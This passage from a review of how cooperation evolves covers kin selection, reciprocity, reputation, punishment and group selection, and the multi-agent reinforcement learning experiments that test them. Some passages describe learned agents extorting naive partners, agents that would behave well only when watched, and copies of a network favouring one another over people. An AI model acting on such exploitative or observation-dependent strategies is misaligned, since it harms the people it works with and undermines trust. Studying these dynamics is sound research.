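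For such cases van Veelen adds terms to the rule. If the effect of help is curved, the condition becomes b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ > c, with separate benefits and relatednesses for the straight and curved parts. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, considers this more realistic than forcing everything into one benefit and one cost, but points out that someone using the method must already know how selection turned out. The method therefore describes selection better but does not predict it. The simple rule can make predictions in a simulation, because the designer sets b and c in advance, whereas field biologists can rarely measure either.

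*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compared only the two extremes, robots paired with clones and robots paired at random. Robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help often, in populations of 100 over 500 generations. Robots with random partners became efficient foragers and helped less often than they would have by accident, so selection had made them avoid helping.

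### Parents that feed their young

In these robot experiments, people decided which robots met and which scores counted. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) removed both controls in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. They put up to 2,500 agents in a grid world where plants grew at random. Agents lost energy over time and when they moved, gained it by eating, and died when it ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce one offspring at a time, which appeared beside it and inherited its network weights with small random changes. No score determined which agents reproduced, and agents did not learn during their lives.

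An agent could also turn to a neighbour and give it a plant's worth of energy. Feeding an infant this way did not help the feeder survive. The researchers then made infancy harder, for example by reducing the energy infants got from plants, so that being fed mattered more. Hamilton's rule predicts that parents will feed their offspring more in these conditions, because relatedness between parent and offspring was close to 1.

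Agents fed others more when being fed lengthened infants' lives more, and they directed more of this feeding to their own offspring. The benefit to infants explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale. The amount of feeding was much more closely related to how strongly agents favoured their offspring, which suggests that feeding spread because it reached kin. Because infants are often near their parents, the researchers compared how often agents fed their offspring with how often they faced them.

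Parental care is the easiest kind of altruism to evolve, though. Hamilton noted that older theories could already explain it, because an animal's offspring count towards its own reproductive success. Care for siblings or cousins would have been a harder test of kin selection, but these agents couldn't tell such relatives from strangers.

### Writing kinship into the reward

The evolved robots and foragers had no reward function. Each agent's network determined its behavior, and the agents did not learn during their lives. Rosseau and colleagues instead used agents that learn from a reward that includes their relatives' welfare.

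Each agent has a genotype, which is a string of numbers. The similarity h of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. Agents with the genotypes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 match at three positions out of four, so h = 3/4. An agent's inclusive reward is its own payoff plus everyone else's, each multiplied by similarity:

inclusive reward of i = Pᵢ + Σ h(i, j) Pⱼ, summed over all other agents j

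With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent choosing the row receives these inclusive rewards:

| | h = 3/4, other helps | h = 3/4, other does not | h = 1/4, other helps | h = 1/4, other does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 3.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| **Do not help** | 2.25 | 0 | 2.75 | 0 |

At h = 3/4, helping adds 3/4 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 whatever the other agent does, so both agents do best by helping and the dilemma disappears. At h = 1/4, helping subtracts 0.25, so the dilemma remains.

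Rosseau and colleagues derive two conditions for cooperation, c < hb and hc < b. The first is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r. The second means receiving help is worthwhile for the recipient, which gains b but counts a fraction h of the helper's cost c as its own. Since h is at most 1, the second condition holds whenever the first does.

They tested the reward in two network games. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings and increasingly chooses the action with the higher estimate. In the first game, 64 agents all played one another, one for each possible genotype of six binary values. An agent could tell its opponents apart but could not see their genotypes, so it had to learn separately whether to help each one. Agents learned to help opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to refuse the rest. With ordinary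 selfish rewards, they learned to refuse everyone.

In the second game, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. Each of eight communities contained eight agents with the same genotype, and the researchers varied the number of links between communities. Agents helped more when most of their links were within their own community and when the benefit was large compared with the cost. This resembles a population in which animals stay near their birthplace, which Hamilton called "viscous" and where he expected helping to be most common.

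These results show that the agents learned to do what they were rewarded for. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because genotypes stayed fixed and h is not quite relatedness. In the game with 64 agents, two random genotypes match at half their positions. A pair with h = 1/2 is therefore no more alike than a random pair, and the formula for relatedness gives r = 0. Yet with b = 3 and c = 1, helping adds 0.5 to the inclusive reward, so the agents learn to help. Natural selection acting on the same population would favour helping only when r was above 1/3, which corresponds to h above 2/3.

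The reward could still produce interesting social behaviour in a richer world. Rosseau and colleagues imagine an agent A that shares 60 percent of its genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20 percent. If food is scarce, B and C may fight while A stays on good terms with both. A might mediate between them, or join one in wiping out the other. The researchers plan to try this in a large multiplayer game where agents reproduce and genotypes mutate. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, an earlier version of the work, reported the network games and listed an open-ended world as the next step.

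Engineers can also use Hamilton's rule without genes. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, use it to decide when one robot should give way to another. They replace fitness with productivity, such as how fast a robot approaches its destination, and relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. In a simulation, two robots had to swap places and blocked each other's way. When one had a less important task, it backed up and took the longer route.

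This "relatedness" can be greater than 1. If a robot's own task has an importance of 1 and its neighbour's has an importance of 4, the robot will accept a loss of up to 4 units for each unit its neighbour gains, while the neighbour will accept a loss of only a quarter of a unit. Under the rule, genetic relatedness could not lead an animal to give up more than its relative gains, since even a clone has a relatedness of only 1. Butler and Egerstedt borrowed a formula for weighing costs and benefits, and their robots behave altruistically because the designer ranked their tasks.

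### Identical agents that learn to defect

Agents trained together often have the same weights. Self-play partners are copies of one agent, and large simulations often use one network to control every agent because this speeds up learning. If these agents were animals, they would be clones, and Hamilton's rule would favour helping whenever b was greater than c.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not treat agents that share weights as clones. Suppose helping raises the partner's payoff by b = 3 and lowers the helper's by c = 1. An agent that helps with probability p, and whose partner helps with probability q, then earns 3q − p on average. If the agent learns from its own payoff, it adjusts p as if q were fixed. Helping 10 percentage points more often therefore appears to lower its payoff by 0.1, so it learns to help less. But if its partner uses the same network, q rises by the same amount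 as p, and each agent actually gains 0.2. Selection between pairs of clones would favor helping, because pairs that help more leave more copies.

Experiments show that selfish agents can fail to cooperate even with copies of themselves. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained selfish agents on a repeated game in which an agent could give up 2 points to give its partner 4. When the trained agent played against itself, both copies refused to help. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports similar results for self-play, even under conditions in which people often learn to cooperate. Agents cooperated reliably only when helping was in their own interest regardless of what their partner did, so there was no longer a dilemma.

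Making agents less alike can increase cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by one network. Each agent played with its four neighbours and received its own payoff. Cooperation collapsed as the researchers increased exploration, which is how often agents try actions at random during training. Cooperation fell less when they divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. If sharing a network worked like genetic relatedness, this division should have reduced cooperation, because most neighbours no longer shared a network.

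Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to how the shared network represents the game. The network learns from the mixed experience of all 900 agents, and as exploration increases, it gets worse at distinguishing situations that call for cooperation from those that call for defection. Giving the network data on how far training had progressed and how much agents were exploring delayed the collapse, which supports this explanation. The collapse was also worst when the payoffs strongly favoured defection.

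Identical agents can still learn to cooperate under some conditions. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) examines agents that begin with optimistic estimates of each action's reward. They first defect every time, then learn to change their move after a bad result, and finally reach a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move after a high reward and switches after a low one. Two copies playing Pavlov can keep cooperating. Without random exploration, the copies use the same estimates and always switch together, so when one tries cooperating, the other does too. Random exploration makes the copies act differently, and an agent can then discover that defecting against a cooperator brings a higher reward. The same process may also have contributed to the collapse that Weng and Lee observed.

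A designer can make copies of a network behave more like biological clones by giving each copy the group's total reward, or by selecting whole groups based on their joint return. Either way, the cooperation comes from how the designer distributes reward or chooses survivors, rather than from the shared weights.

### Evolving a kin drive

None of these experiments evolved a drive to help kin in the strict sense of finding a relative's success rewarding in itself. Waibel's robots and the foraging parents evolved inborn behaviour, but they had no reward function and could not learn, so no one could test whether the behaviour would survive further learning. Rosseau and colleagues do reward their agents for a relative's success, but they wrote that reward themselves. Even in the evolving world they propose, mutations would change only which agents count as relatives, and the rule that rewards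 agents for their relatives' success would stay fixed.

A direct test would make concern for others heritable. Each agent's reward could be its own payoff plus w times its partner's, as in the helping game, with w starting near zero and mutating when agents reproduce. An agent then learns to help when w is greater than c/b, while selection favours helping when r is greater than c/b. If agents face many situations with different costs and benefits, only w = r leads them to make the choice selection favours every time. Selection should therefore produce agents that value a sibling's payoff half as much as their own. If every situation had b = 3 and c = 1, any w above 1/3 would produce the same behaviour, so selection could not determine how much the agents cared. Varied opportunities to help may therefore be as important as kinship.

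An agent with such a drive would also need a way to identify relatives. In the games of Rosseau and colleagues, the software calculates h from the genotypes and includes it in the reward, and each agent learns from that reward which individuals to help. Animals have no such source of information, and even these agents would not know how to treat a new opponent. The foraging parents received a signal that identified their offspring, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that agents with memory might learn to recognise their young without it.

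To test how much this signal mattered, they removed it in one set of simulations. In another, they kept it but had infants appear at random places instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much agents fed their young. The random birthplaces weakened it more, so staying close to relatives was more important than recognising them.

An agent that evolved among relatives might help whoever is nearby. Waibel and colleagues' robots could not tell clones from strangers, so a robot that had evolved to share would also share with strangers. This would look like general kindness, and it would last as long as the robot's weights stayed the same. But if its descendants continued to live among strangers, selection would gradually remove the sharing.

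Agents that recognised kin by a visible sign could keep helping relatives in groups that included non-relatives. Copies of a network might identify one another by a distinctive way of moving or responding, but a drive to help based on that sign would exclude people. An agent could also exploit the drive by giving the sign to receive help without helping others.

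## Repeated interaction: reciprocity, reputation and punishment

People also help unrelated friends and allies. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that such help can evolve if recipients tend to repay it later. Cheats, who accept help and give none, could undermine this arrangement, but Trivers showed how selection can work against them. He applied his theory to fish that eat parasites off other fish, to the warning calls of birds, and to people.

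He argued that many human emotions regulate these exchanges. Friendship inclines us to help those who are likely to help us, and gratitude prompts us to repay them. Moral anger overrides our affection for people who cheat us and makes cheating less rewarding for them. Guilt leads someone who has cheated to make amends before the relationship ends. Selection should also favour faking these emotions, such as showing guilt without intending to reform, and then suspicion of people whose feelings seem false.

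However, friendship may involve more than exchange. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) compare helping someone to lending money. People need help most when they are sick or injured, which is also when they are least likely to repay it, so a careful lender would abandon them. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people therefore evolved to become hard to replace, so that others have a stake in keeping them alive. No player falls ill or becomes irreplaceable in the games described below, so these games can test only the part of Trivers's account that concerns returned favours.

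### When returning favours pays

In 1981, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton worked out how likely two players must be to meet again for reciprocity to survive. After each round, the same two players play another with probability w. (This w is unrelated to the weight that an agent puts on another's payoff.) A player using tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

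A relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain b − c in every round, so over the whole relationship each expects (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always defects, meaning one who never helps, gains b from tit-for-tat in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat resists constant defection when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round, w, must exceed 1/3, so relationships need to last only slightly more than 1.5 rounds on average. At w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players expect 20 points each, while a constant defector gets 3 from a tit-for-tat partner. Defecting in every other round also beats tit-for-tat only when w is below 1/3.

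The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with w in place of r. In a repeated game, helping makes the partner more likely to help later, but the partner can do so only if the two meet again.

Tit-for-tat has more trouble getting started than surviving. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 point in the first round of each relationship and gains nothing. At w = 0.9, it breaks even once one partner in 21 also uses tit-for-tat, because the 20 points gained with that partner offset the 1 point lost to each of the 20 defectors. Pairing cooperative agents with each other would therefore help reciprocity get started.

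Cooperation can break down even in an established population of reciprocators. *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1995) addresses a long dispute over whether tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable. Players who always help earn exactly as much among tit-for-tat players as the tit-for-tat players do, so selection does not remove them. If they become common by chance, defectors can exploit them and spread. Errors are also a problem. When one tit-for-tat player refuses to help by accident, its partner retaliates, and the two keep retaliating until another accident stops them. Guilt and forgiveness would help, because an apology can end the cycle.

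### Why simple learners end in mutual defection

Learning agents often fail to discover reciprocity even when it would benefit them. For example, Baker trained selfish agents that refused to help copies of themselves. A favour in their game gave the recipient twice what the helper gave up, so reciprocity could benefit the agents if the chance of another round exceeded 1/2, and that chance was 0.9.

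When training begins, both agents act more or less at random, so neither one's help depends on what the other did. An agent that helps loses points and gets nothing in return, so each learns to help less. Soon there is hardly any help left to reciprocate. An agent that then starts helping on its own only loses points, so both continue not to help.

As with copies that share a network, each agent's learning rule treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. It ignores the possibility that rewarding a partner for helping could teach it to help more. A fixed tit-for-tat partner avoids this problem because it already responds to what the learner does, and Baker reports that a learner trained against one does learn to cooperate. The difficulty arises when two learners have to discover reciprocity at the same time.

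### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

A simplified version of the helping game shows what an agent could gain by looking ahead. Suppose agent A returns a fraction k of its partner B's favours and otherwise never helps. If B helps in a fraction q of the rounds, then over a long game A averages (3 − k)q per round and B averages (3k − 1)q.

An ordinary learner in A's position treats q as fixed, so it finds that returning fewer favours always saves points. But B profits from helping only while k is above 1/3. Once k falls below that, B learns to stop, and both end up with nothing. If A took B's learning into account, it would keep k above 1/3.

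Jakob Foerster and colleagues built this kind of foresight into a training method in 2018. They called it LOLA, for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. An ordinary learner tries to increase J(own policy, partner's policy), where J is its expected reward. A LOLA agent tries to increase

J(own policy, partner's policy + Δ),

where Δ is the change that the partner would make to its policy by learning for one or more steps. Since Δ depends on how the agent treats its partner, the agent gets credit for making the partner more helpful. Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of which the helping game is one version. However, the method needs access to the partner's network and an assumption about how the partner learns.

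### Extortion

Foresight does not necessarily make an agent fair. The table shows what A and B earn per round once B has learned its best reply.

| Share of favours A returns | B's best reply | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (tit-for-tat) | Always help | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | Always help | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | Always help | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | Never help | 0 | 0 |

A does best by returning just over a third of B's favours, which leaves B with almost nothing. If A returns half, it earns five times as much as B, however often B helps. B can reduce A's earnings only by helping less, which also reduces B's own earnings.

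In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that they called extortion. Repetition alone therefore does not guarantee fairness. Even when a relationship lasts indefinitely and both sides gain from it, one side can take nearly all the benefit if the other adapts and has nowhere else to go. Reciprocity protects a player only if that player can withhold help without serious harm to itself, which a much weaker party may be unable to do.

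Extortion has limits, though, and works best against partners that learn. If two agents each return half of the other's favours, the help soon dies out and both earn nothing. The same happens when an extortioner meets a tit-for-tat player. Selection would therefore remove extortioners from a population made up mostly of tit-for-tat players, because tit-for-tat players earn 2 points per round with one another.

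### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, showed that extortion can be a step towards cooperation. They also removed the need to look inside the partner's network, because their learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games with the same partner and can observe how the partner changes between games. The partner is a "naive" learner that remembers only the current game and updates its policy after each batch of games. The learning-aware agent updates its policy only at the end of the series, so its reward includes whatever it gained by influencing the partner.

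For this to work, the training rule has to assign credit correctly. A naive learner plays many games in parallel and learns from their average. If it plays 100 games, a partner's helpful act in one of them has only about a hundredth of the influence on what it learns, but the resulting change affects all 100 games that follow. The new rule therefore credits each act with what the agent earned afterwards across all the parallel games. When Meulemans and colleagues used a rule that ignored the parallel games, groups of agents fell into mutual defection.

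Learning-aware agents that trained only with naive learners became extortioners. They defected little at the start of a series, while the partner was learning to cooperate, and exploited the partner towards the end. When two extortioners then trained together, they began to cooperate. Each had learned to make its partner benefit from helping, so each now gained by helping more.

Groups containing both naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain this as a balance of two pressures on learning-aware agents. They have a reason to stop defecting when some partners are naive, because they can teach those partners to cooperate, and a reason to stop extorting when other partners are learning-aware, because those partners give in less quickly.

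The same explanation accounts for a puzzling feature of LOLA. Agents that looked a few learning steps ahead cooperated, but agents that looked many steps ahead did badly because each tried to extort the other.

The team also tested a two-player version of Clean Up, in which players earn points by picking apples that grow only if someone spends time cleaning a nearby river. Players can "zap" each other, which freezes the target for a while. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group zapped less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods. They still exploited naive partners, who did more than their share of the cleaning.

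Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without dividing agents into naive and learning-aware ones. Their agents used sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models. These can adapt to a partner during a game, from the record of its moves, without changing their weights. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and the rest against a simple program. The program chose its moves according to five random probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

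Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another under two training algorithms. When the researchers told the agents who their partner was, or removed the random programs, the agents learned to defect. With either change, they no longer needed to work out what sort of partner they had from its behaviour.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation one step at a time. First they trained an agent only against the random programs, and it learned to find the best reply to each during the game. Then they froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second learned to extort the first. Finally, they trained two such extortioners together, and both became more cooperative, first within each game and then across training.

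This result matters for current AI systems because language models also adapt to the interaction history in their context. A varied set of partners may be enough to produce cooperation, without a special training rule. But the agents never had any concern for one another. They cooperated because each could pressure the other, so a partner that could not apply pressure would have no protection.

### Randomly shared rewards

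Baker encouraged reciprocity by changing the rewards during training. In each episode, he randomly divided the agents into groups whose members shared rewards in random proportions. In the game where a favour lowers the helper's score by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, an agent gains by helping if its partner's score counts for more than a third of its own reward. An agent might therefore have a strong reason to help a partner in one episode and no reason in the next.

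The agents also received unreliable information about who shared rewards with whom, and some had better information than others. An agent unsure whether a partner shared rewards with it could judge by the partner's behaviour, since a partner that helped was more likely to do so. Baker expected agents to learn from this uncertainty to respond to how others treated them.

In the tests, Baker removed all reward sharing and told the agents it was gone. The agents still cooperated with copies of themselves, and they refused a constant defector more often than a constant helper. Uncertainty about reward sharing made reciprocity emerge faster. When agents in a group shared their rewards almost equally and knew exactly who was in the group, reciprocity never emerged.

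The agents also learned to respond to reputations. In groups of three, two played at a time while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a player it had only observed. The agent usually helped a player that had always helped and refused one that had always defected. A harder test required it to stay loyal to a cooperative partner that had since played against a defector. Agents did this imperfectly, and only if they had often trained against past copies of themselves. In later experiments, Baker found that reputations emerged more reliably when training also included agents that gained from others' losses.

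Teams formed in two further games. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each chose a partner or sat out. Two agents that chose each other got 2 points each, while an agent whose choice was not returned lost 2. Selfish agents formed no teams, but agents trained with shared rewards formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode. In Oasis, three agents had enough food for two, and they could attack one another. Two often teamed up against the third, which in some versions suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths.

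Baker's training rules made agents benefit from one another's success, varied how much they benefited, and created the uncertainty. The agents learned to reciprocate, track reputations and form stable pairs. Since they still did these things after the shared rewards were removed, the behaviours must have been stored in the policy. But the agents were no longer learning during the tests, so they had no opportunity to unlearn the behaviours.

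### Reputation

Direct reciprocity cannot explain why people help someone they will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity can, if others hear about it and treat the helper better as a result. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a condition for it that has the same form as the others:

q > c/b

Here q is the probability of knowing another player's reputation. Suppose everyone helps unless they know the other player is a defector. Each helper then gains b − c per meeting with another helper. A rare defector gains b whenever its partner doesn't know its reputation, for an average of (1 − q)b. Helpers do better when b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers do better only if they recognise a defector more than a third of the time. Researchers have run this kind of donor game with language models.

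However, reputations alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agents did cooperate when reputations were combined with an added reward. The reason is probably the same as for tit-for-tat. A good reputation helps an agent only if others already treat agents with good reputations better, and agents acting at random don't.

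*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared people with agents that had a built-in concern for reputation. The 120 people and 120 trained agents played the five-player version of Clean Up. In one condition, every player had a different colour, and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the other, each player saw the rest as identical and did not have this information.

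Each agent received a point per apple plus an extra reward that depended on how its cleaning, c_self, compared with the group's average, c̄:

extra reward = −α × max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β × max(c_self − c̄, 0)

α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β was between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent lost 2.7 points for cleaning one unit less than average, but only 0.18 for cleaning one unit more. The extra reward is never positive, so it works more like shame than pride. The small penalty for cleaning more than average represents a dislike of being exploited.

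People and agents both cleaned much more, and collected more apples, when players were identifiable. Both also took turns cleaning instead of dividing the river into territories. The model was not designed to produce turn-taking, so this match is more informative than the effect of anonymity, which the reward formula makes likely.

In a later version of the study, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that other motives might explain the human results. People who cannot see who is cleaning also cannot return favours or shame free-riders, so the experiment does not isolate a desire to look good. The agents also had an advantage that evolution would have to supply. The software specified for them that cleaning was the behaviour that mattered, and it measured everyone's contribution.

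By the end of training, the extra reward was small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it mainly helped the group discover cleaning. A weak drive can therefore have a large effect if it helps learners escape mutual defection. But this drive worked only when contributions were visible, and agents with it would have little reason to behave well when unobserved.

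### Punishment

Punishing offenders can itself be a social dilemma, as it was for the villagers who shared a pasture. In the version of Clean Up that McKee and colleagues describe, a player could spend 4 points to take 40 from another. A selfish player gains from this only if the target's later behaviour brings the punisher at least four extra apples. If the target starts cleaning the river, the other three players benefit without spending any points.

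In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by rewarding punishers. Their agents collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps and then reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. Agents found it very hard to connect the loss with the berry that had caused it.

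In some populations, eating the poisonous berry broke a taboo. The other agents then saw the offender in a different colour, and an agent that punished it gained a net 15 points while the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20. A third set of populations also had a taboo on a harmless berry, and Köster and colleagues call this extra taboo a silly rule.

Agents without any taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In the other populations, agents first learned to punish offenders accurately, and only then learned to avoid forbidden berries. Agents with a second, useless taboo got more practice at both. They ate less poison than agents with one taboo and were less likely to relapse into punishing the innocent. Their group also scored more in the middle of training, but the advantage later disappeared, perhaps because enforcing the useless taboo lowered their score.

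These agents learned to enforce rules without needing moral anger, because the environment identified offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The silly rule also shows that enforcement can make agents obey a rule whether or not it helps anyone. If training did produce a drive to punish rule-breakers, agents might apply it to whatever rules they happened to be trained under.

In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) made sanctions compulsory. In one of their games, members of a settlement could be foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Only foraging and hunting produced food, but the settlement also needed cleaners to remove waste and soldiers to stop raids. Each individual learned by trial and error which role brought the most reward. A table of rules determined how much members of each role had to give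 to or take from members of every other role. The program repeatedly altered the table and kept a change if the group did better on average.

Without sanctions, everyone foraged, because hunting earned points only if enough neighbours hunted too, and cleaning and guarding earned none. With sanctions, the groups learned to fill all the roles they needed. Under one successful set of rules, hunters took 1.45 points from foragers and gave 0.60 to cleaners. In the two hardest versions of a second game, about grazing on a shared pasture, only 4 and 7 of the 30 attempts produced rules that kept the pasture alive.

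Groups with sanctions also did better than groups of altruists, whose rewards were based on their neighbours' payoffs, so good incentives can coordinate a group more effectively than altruism. But the individuals in groups with sanctions remained selfish, and a cleaner would have no reason to continue if the payments stopped. Individuals also could not decide whether to sanction, and the rules were selected for how much they benefited the group, so Yaman and colleagues left out the hardest part of the problem.

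### When the game is about to end

A game with a known end can help show whether an agent helps because of a drive or as a strategy. In the last of ten rounds, a selfish player gains nothing by helping, because its partner will have no chance to return the help. If both players expect to defect in round ten, a selfish player has no reason to help in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But an agent with a strong enough drive to help gains by helping in every round, including the last.

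Cooperation in the last round of a game is stronger evidence of a drive than cooperation earlier on, especially if the partner cannot tell anyone else what happened. Baker cites 1982 work by economists showing that selfish players may cooperate for much of a game with a known end if they suspect that their partner uses tit-for-tat or prefers to cooperate. Later experiments with people supported this.

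By this standard, the evidence for drives in the trained agents is weak. According to Baker, a learner that trains against tit-for-tat in a game of fixed length cooperates until the last step and then defects. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents exploited naive partners most towards the end. Baker's own agents were given the number of rounds played but not the number remaining, so even when they helped a well-behaved player in the final round, they could not detect that it was the last.

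Weis and colleagues' agents are a less clear case because they cooperated even though their games always lasted 100 rounds. The researchers chose this length because, for their small networks, it would be much like a game without an end. The agents probably kept cooperating because they could not track when the game would end, and a more capable agent might defect. By contrast, people in the experiment that McCullough and colleagues reviewed paid to punish players whom they would not meet in the next round.

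Still, repeated interaction may be a promising setting for evolving drives, because simple learners often fail to discover the benefits of helping on their own. Two selfish learners who end up refusing to help each other earn nothing, while two learners with an inborn desire to return favours could earn 2 points each per round. If selection acted on points, it could favour this desire even though reciprocity is also in each agent's own interest. Training methods that teach selfish agents to reciprocate would remove much of this advantage.

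Selection could not change the reward function in any of these experiments. Baker, and McKee and colleagues, wrote the social rewards themselves, and the learning-aware agents had no social rewards. The test suggested for kin could be adapted by making two reward weights heritable, one on returning favours and one on punishing cheats. The evolved agents would then keep learning while they played games with a known end, and the experimenters would check whether they still helped in the last round.

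A desire to punish cheats even when doing so permanently harms the punisher would be harder to evolve. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) models how such a preference could spread genetically through a population that initially lacks it. In the model, punishers' behaviour is "more punishing than kind", but it is still altruistic because they lose out while their group benefits. Within a single group, members who leave the punishing to others always do better than those who punish. The preference can therefore spread only if groups with more punishers do well enough to make up for their members' losses from punishing.

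## Choosing partners and selecting whole groups

Cooperation can spread even when cooperators do worse than selfish members within every group. Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and one with two. Everyone has one offspring, plus half an offspring for each cooperator in the group, but helping leaves each cooperator with one fewer offspring.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
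|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Total offspring | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators after | 76% | 11% | 57% |

Non-cooperators have one more offspring than cooperators in each group, so the share of cooperators falls in both. But the more cooperative group has more than twice as many offspring as the other, and most of them are cooperators, so their overall share rises. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Biologists call the process group selection because whole groups succeed or fail according to how their members behave together.

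The result depends on assortment, the tendency of cooperators to interact with each other more often than they would by chance. In this example, a cooperator has an average of 5.8 cooperators among its nine groupmates, and a non-cooperator has 3.2. The extra 2.6 give the cooperator 1.3 more offspring. Cooperating reduces its offspring by only 0.5, after counting the 0.5 it gets back from its own help, so cooperators have more offspring on average. If each group had started with five cooperators, their share would have fallen from 50 to 42 percent.

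### Why groups have to keep forming anew

The gain is temporary if the two groups never mix. If they keep growing and the benefit still depends on the share of cooperators in each, the overall share of cooperators peaks at 64 percent after three generations. By then about 96 percent of the population belongs to the more cooperative group, so selection between groups has little further effect. The share of cooperators inside that group keeps falling, and by the sixth generation they make up only 45 percent of the population.

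Something therefore has to keep creating groups with different shares of cooperators. Randomly shuffling everyone into new groups of ten would not be enough, for the same reason that helping dies out when players meet at random. Similarly, in the model in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, cooperation cannot spread from a lone cooperator when groups form at random, but it can spread if individuals are sufficiently likely to join others like themselves.

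Random mixing can work if each group grows from a few founders. A group founded by two cooperators will consist entirely of cooperators, apart from mutants and newcomers, however large it becomes. According to *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, researchers produced Simpson's paradox this way in the laboratory, using small founding groups of *E. coli* in which some bacteria made a substance that benefited the others. But researchers who looked for the same effect in natural colonies of another bacterium did not find it.

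Population crashes can also create new differences between groups. In the simulated bacteria of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, cheats spread until there was too little of the shared substance to support the whole population. It shrank, and some of the small groups that remained happened to contain only cooperators. Those groups grew fastest and restored the population, and then cheats began to spread again.

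### The dispute over group selection

Until the second half of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that animals evolve to act for the good of their group, without asking what would stop selfish members from taking over. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) describes how criticism of this assumption led most biologists to dismiss group selection, while kin selection became the leading alternative. Later models of group selection allowed for selfishness within groups, as the example above does. Hamilton himself then showed that kin selection and group selection could be descriptions of the same process.

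Both descriptions give the same increase in the share of cooperators across the two groups. On the group selection account, the difference between the groups raises the share by 12 percentage points and competition within them lowers it by 5.3, for a net gain of 6.7. On the kin selection account, cooperators gain 1.3 offspring from having more helpful groupmates and lose 0.5 by helping. Multiplying the difference, 0.8, by the variance in cooperation, 0.25, and dividing by the average of 3 offspring also gives 6.7 points.

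Most biologists accept that the theories are equivalent in this sense, but Kramer and Meunier report that a growing number do not. Some would rebuild the study of social behaviour around group selection, which makes the conflict between levels of selection visible as it happens. Others consider group selection unnecessary, since kin selection also covers populations that don't divide into separate groups and better predicts which behaviour will eventually win. They also disagree about whether a group can become adapted in the way an organism does. The debate was still going in October 2026, when *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) examined what each theory is supposed to explain. It matters more to people who train agents that, under either theory, help that disadvantages the helper spreads only with assortment, so they need to know what could produce assortment.

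### Two games about shared resources

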